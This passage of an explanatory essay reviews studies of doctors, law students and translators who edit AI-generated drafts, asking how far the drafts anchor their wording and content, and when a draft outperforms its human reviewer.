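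The doctors who could edit the text directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, or 23.6%. They did fix clear mistakes. For example, a doctor corrected a draft that assured patients no needle goes into the eye during the operation, because surgeons use needles for some steps. But one doctor, who normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, left in advice that they could do it after one week, because the draft was "not completely wrong". Another said that AI answers "can manipulate our thinking".

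Doctors may have left such advice alone partly to save time. They took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds to work from a draft, but 50 seconds when they changed the draft. The saving came from the drafts they sent unchanged, so a doctor who corrected every small disagreement would have saved almost no time.

Other doctors in the study still rated the edited answers as more accurate, more complete and safer than those written from scratch. They judged 14 of the answers written from scratch to be harmful, and seven of the edited ones. Part of the difference is due to length. Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, and some were so short that they were misleading. In one, the doctor told patients to resume their daily activities after surgery without mentioning any exceptions. The edited answers averaged 335 characters, which was long enough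 to include exceptions.

These ratings probably wouldn't reveal that a doctor's advice had changed. A colleague who thinks one week is reasonable will approve the answer without knowing that its sender would otherwise have said two. The change may even be an advantage for a hospital. One of the doctors pointed out that different surgeons name different dates for a follow-up visit and that a hospital would want them all to give the same one. The danger is greater if the draft is wrong. Physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues sent many faulty drafts unedited.

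Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier study of drafted patient replies, published by Chen, Guevara and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, among the work reporting lower workloads and better replies. They also cite it for the concern that physicians rely on the draft instead of their own clinical judgment.

### Law students who revised their own memos

No legal study seems to have followed the Seoul experiment's design by having the same lawyers write a document alone and also edit a machine's version. The closest evidence is *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial at the University of Minnesota in which about 100 second- and third-year law students did four tasks in a row.

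1. They read five legal sources on restrictions that can bind later owners of an object, and wrote a memo summarizing the rule. A random half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had 75 minutes.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions about the material without AI, in ten minutes.
3. They wrote a second memo, applying the rule to a client's problem. Nobody used AI, but everyone could consult their first memo. They had 60 minutes.
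4. Everyone revised the second memo with Gemini, in 20 minutes.

In the first task, the students with AI worked faster and their memos were 50% to 70% better, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. They also did better on the third task, when nobody had AI. The researchers had expected students who relied on AI at the start to understand the law less well.

Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that this later advantage disappears after accounting for the quality of the first memo. Schwarcz concludes that AI had helped the students understand the law. Having a better memo to consult may also have helped. Either way, text that a student produced with AI influenced work the student later did alone. The influence was good here, and the students had been told to read the sources and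 check Gemini's summary against them. If the summary had misstated the rule, the mistake could have ended up in the client's advice in the same way.

In the last task, weaker memos improved but stronger ones got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* quotes the paper as finding "a modest deterioration" in many cases. Schwarcz suspects that the students were tired after nearly three hours and short of time, so they accepted changes that made precise wording vaguer. Writers also tend to overlook ambiguity in their own text because they know what they meant.

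These students had already worked through the problem and written their own analysis, which should have made it easier to reject a worse version. The trial therefore suggests that working through a problem first is not enough to protect a reviewer who is tired and rushed. Because the students did not start from an AI draft, the trial can't show how often a lawyer who does would adopt the draft's argument or miss one that it left out.

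The decline is also uncertain, because no group revised without AI. Grading is never perfectly consistent, so some memos with high first scores were probably lucky, and some with low scores unlucky. If graders had scored the same memos twice with no revision, the top group's scores would have tended to fall and the bottom group's to rise. This effect, called regression to the mean, would make AI seem to narrow the gap between the groups more than it did.

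The trial was also more orderly than legal practice. In a discussion under Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), one of the researchers called the division into separate tasks the trial's biggest artificial constraint and said this division may be one reason AI helped the students reason better later.

### When the draft chooses the content

In translation, the source text limits how much the draft can anchor the post-editor. Suppose an engine translates a German instruction as "discontinue your blood thinner five days before surgery". A post-editor who would have written "stop taking" may leave "discontinue", but the patient still gets the right number of days. If the engine writes "three days", anyone can show the error by pointing to the German. Because a translator has little freedom to change the content, the draft can influence little besides wording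 without causing an error.

A clinician has much more freedom than a translator to choose what to emphasize. A draft hospital course might describe the bleeding during surgery in detail and give the patient's kidney results half a sentence. A doctor writing alone might have started with the kidneys, because they explain why this patient needs five days off the drug. Every statement in the draft is true, so checking each one against the chart would not reveal the difference in emphasis.

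In a brief, the draft can influence the choice of argument. Suppose the draft's defense is that the patient sued too late. The hospital's lawyer looks up the cases, corrects a page number and tightens the prose, but never considers arguing that something else caused the patient's bleeding. Despite this careful review, the model's output has determined the defense. The lawyer has no reference text to check that choice against, so nothing outside the draft would prompt the lawyer to reconsider it.

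The evidence that drafts anchor editors on content is weaker than the evidence that they anchor editors on wording. The doctor who kept the one-week advice is a clear case, but only one. Similarity scores like those from Seoul don't separate wording from content. In the hospital-course study by Small and colleagues, residents added less to the model's drafts than to the physicians', which could mean either that the model's drafts were more complete or that the residents accepted the model's selection. A participant in the summarization study by Lai and colleagues admitted to deferring to the drafts, but we don't know what that person would have included without them.

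Researchers could test whether a draft steers the doctor or lawyer editing it with the method that Scourneau and De Faria Pires used for vocabulary. They could give some doctors a draft that advises one week and others an equally defensible draft that advises two, then count how many final replies kept the draft's number. A third group, with no draft, would show what doctors advise on their own. For lawyers, the two drafts could make different arguments for the same client. None of the clinical or legal experiments described here did this.

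One precaution is to decide on the main point before opening the draft. The surgeon could write down "five days, because of the kidneys", and the lawyer could list the possible defenses. The Seoul physicians wrote entire notes first and still kept most of the machine's wording, so the precaution may have little effect on style. It could help more with content, since a reviewer who has written "five days" can see that the draft has three.

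### When the draft is better than the writer

Staying close to a draft is harmful only if the draft is worse than what the reviewer would have written. The doctors in Seoul and India produced better-rated texts with drafts than without them. In the earlier Minnesota trial by Choi and colleagues, where GPT-4 improved the work, the weakest students gained most.

Liu, Riley and colleagues found that people who started with a worse machine draft finished with a worse translation, although editing removed most of the difference. Raters scored German translations by the number and seriousness of their errors, so lower is better. Professional translations from scratch scored 3.79. Post-edited GPT-4 drafts scored significantly better, at 2.98, while post-edited drafts from a mediocre engine scored about the same as translations from scratch, at 3.83. The two kinds of draft were 3.15 points apart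 before editing and 0.85 apart afterward.

Sometimes the unedited draft does best. Choi and Schwarcz (2025), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found that GPT-4 with carefully written prompts outscored the average student, whether or not the student had access to it. They suggest that removing people from some tasks entirely may become advantageous. The correctness ratings from Seoul could support the same argument, which gets stronger as models improve.

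In medicine, average ratings are a poor basis for deciding whether to use a reviewer. If one note in 50 includes an invented splint, the average on a five-point scale hardly changes, but the next doctor may act on the error. A reviewer who removes the splint but makes the other 49 notes very slightly worse could still be worth having.

A draft may also help with most patients but mislead the doctor about an unusual one. If most people stop a blood thinner three days before surgery, a draft with "three days" will usually protect against a careless doctor's mistake. For a patient with poor kidneys, the same draft steers a careful doctor away from the right answer. Ratings averaged over many cases would mostly reflect the ordinary patients.

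The people who gain most from a good draft may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong. A junior doctor benefits from a complete, well-organized note but has less experience to help them spot a plausible mistake. In Seoul, the physician who left the splint and dressing in the note was the least experienced of the six.
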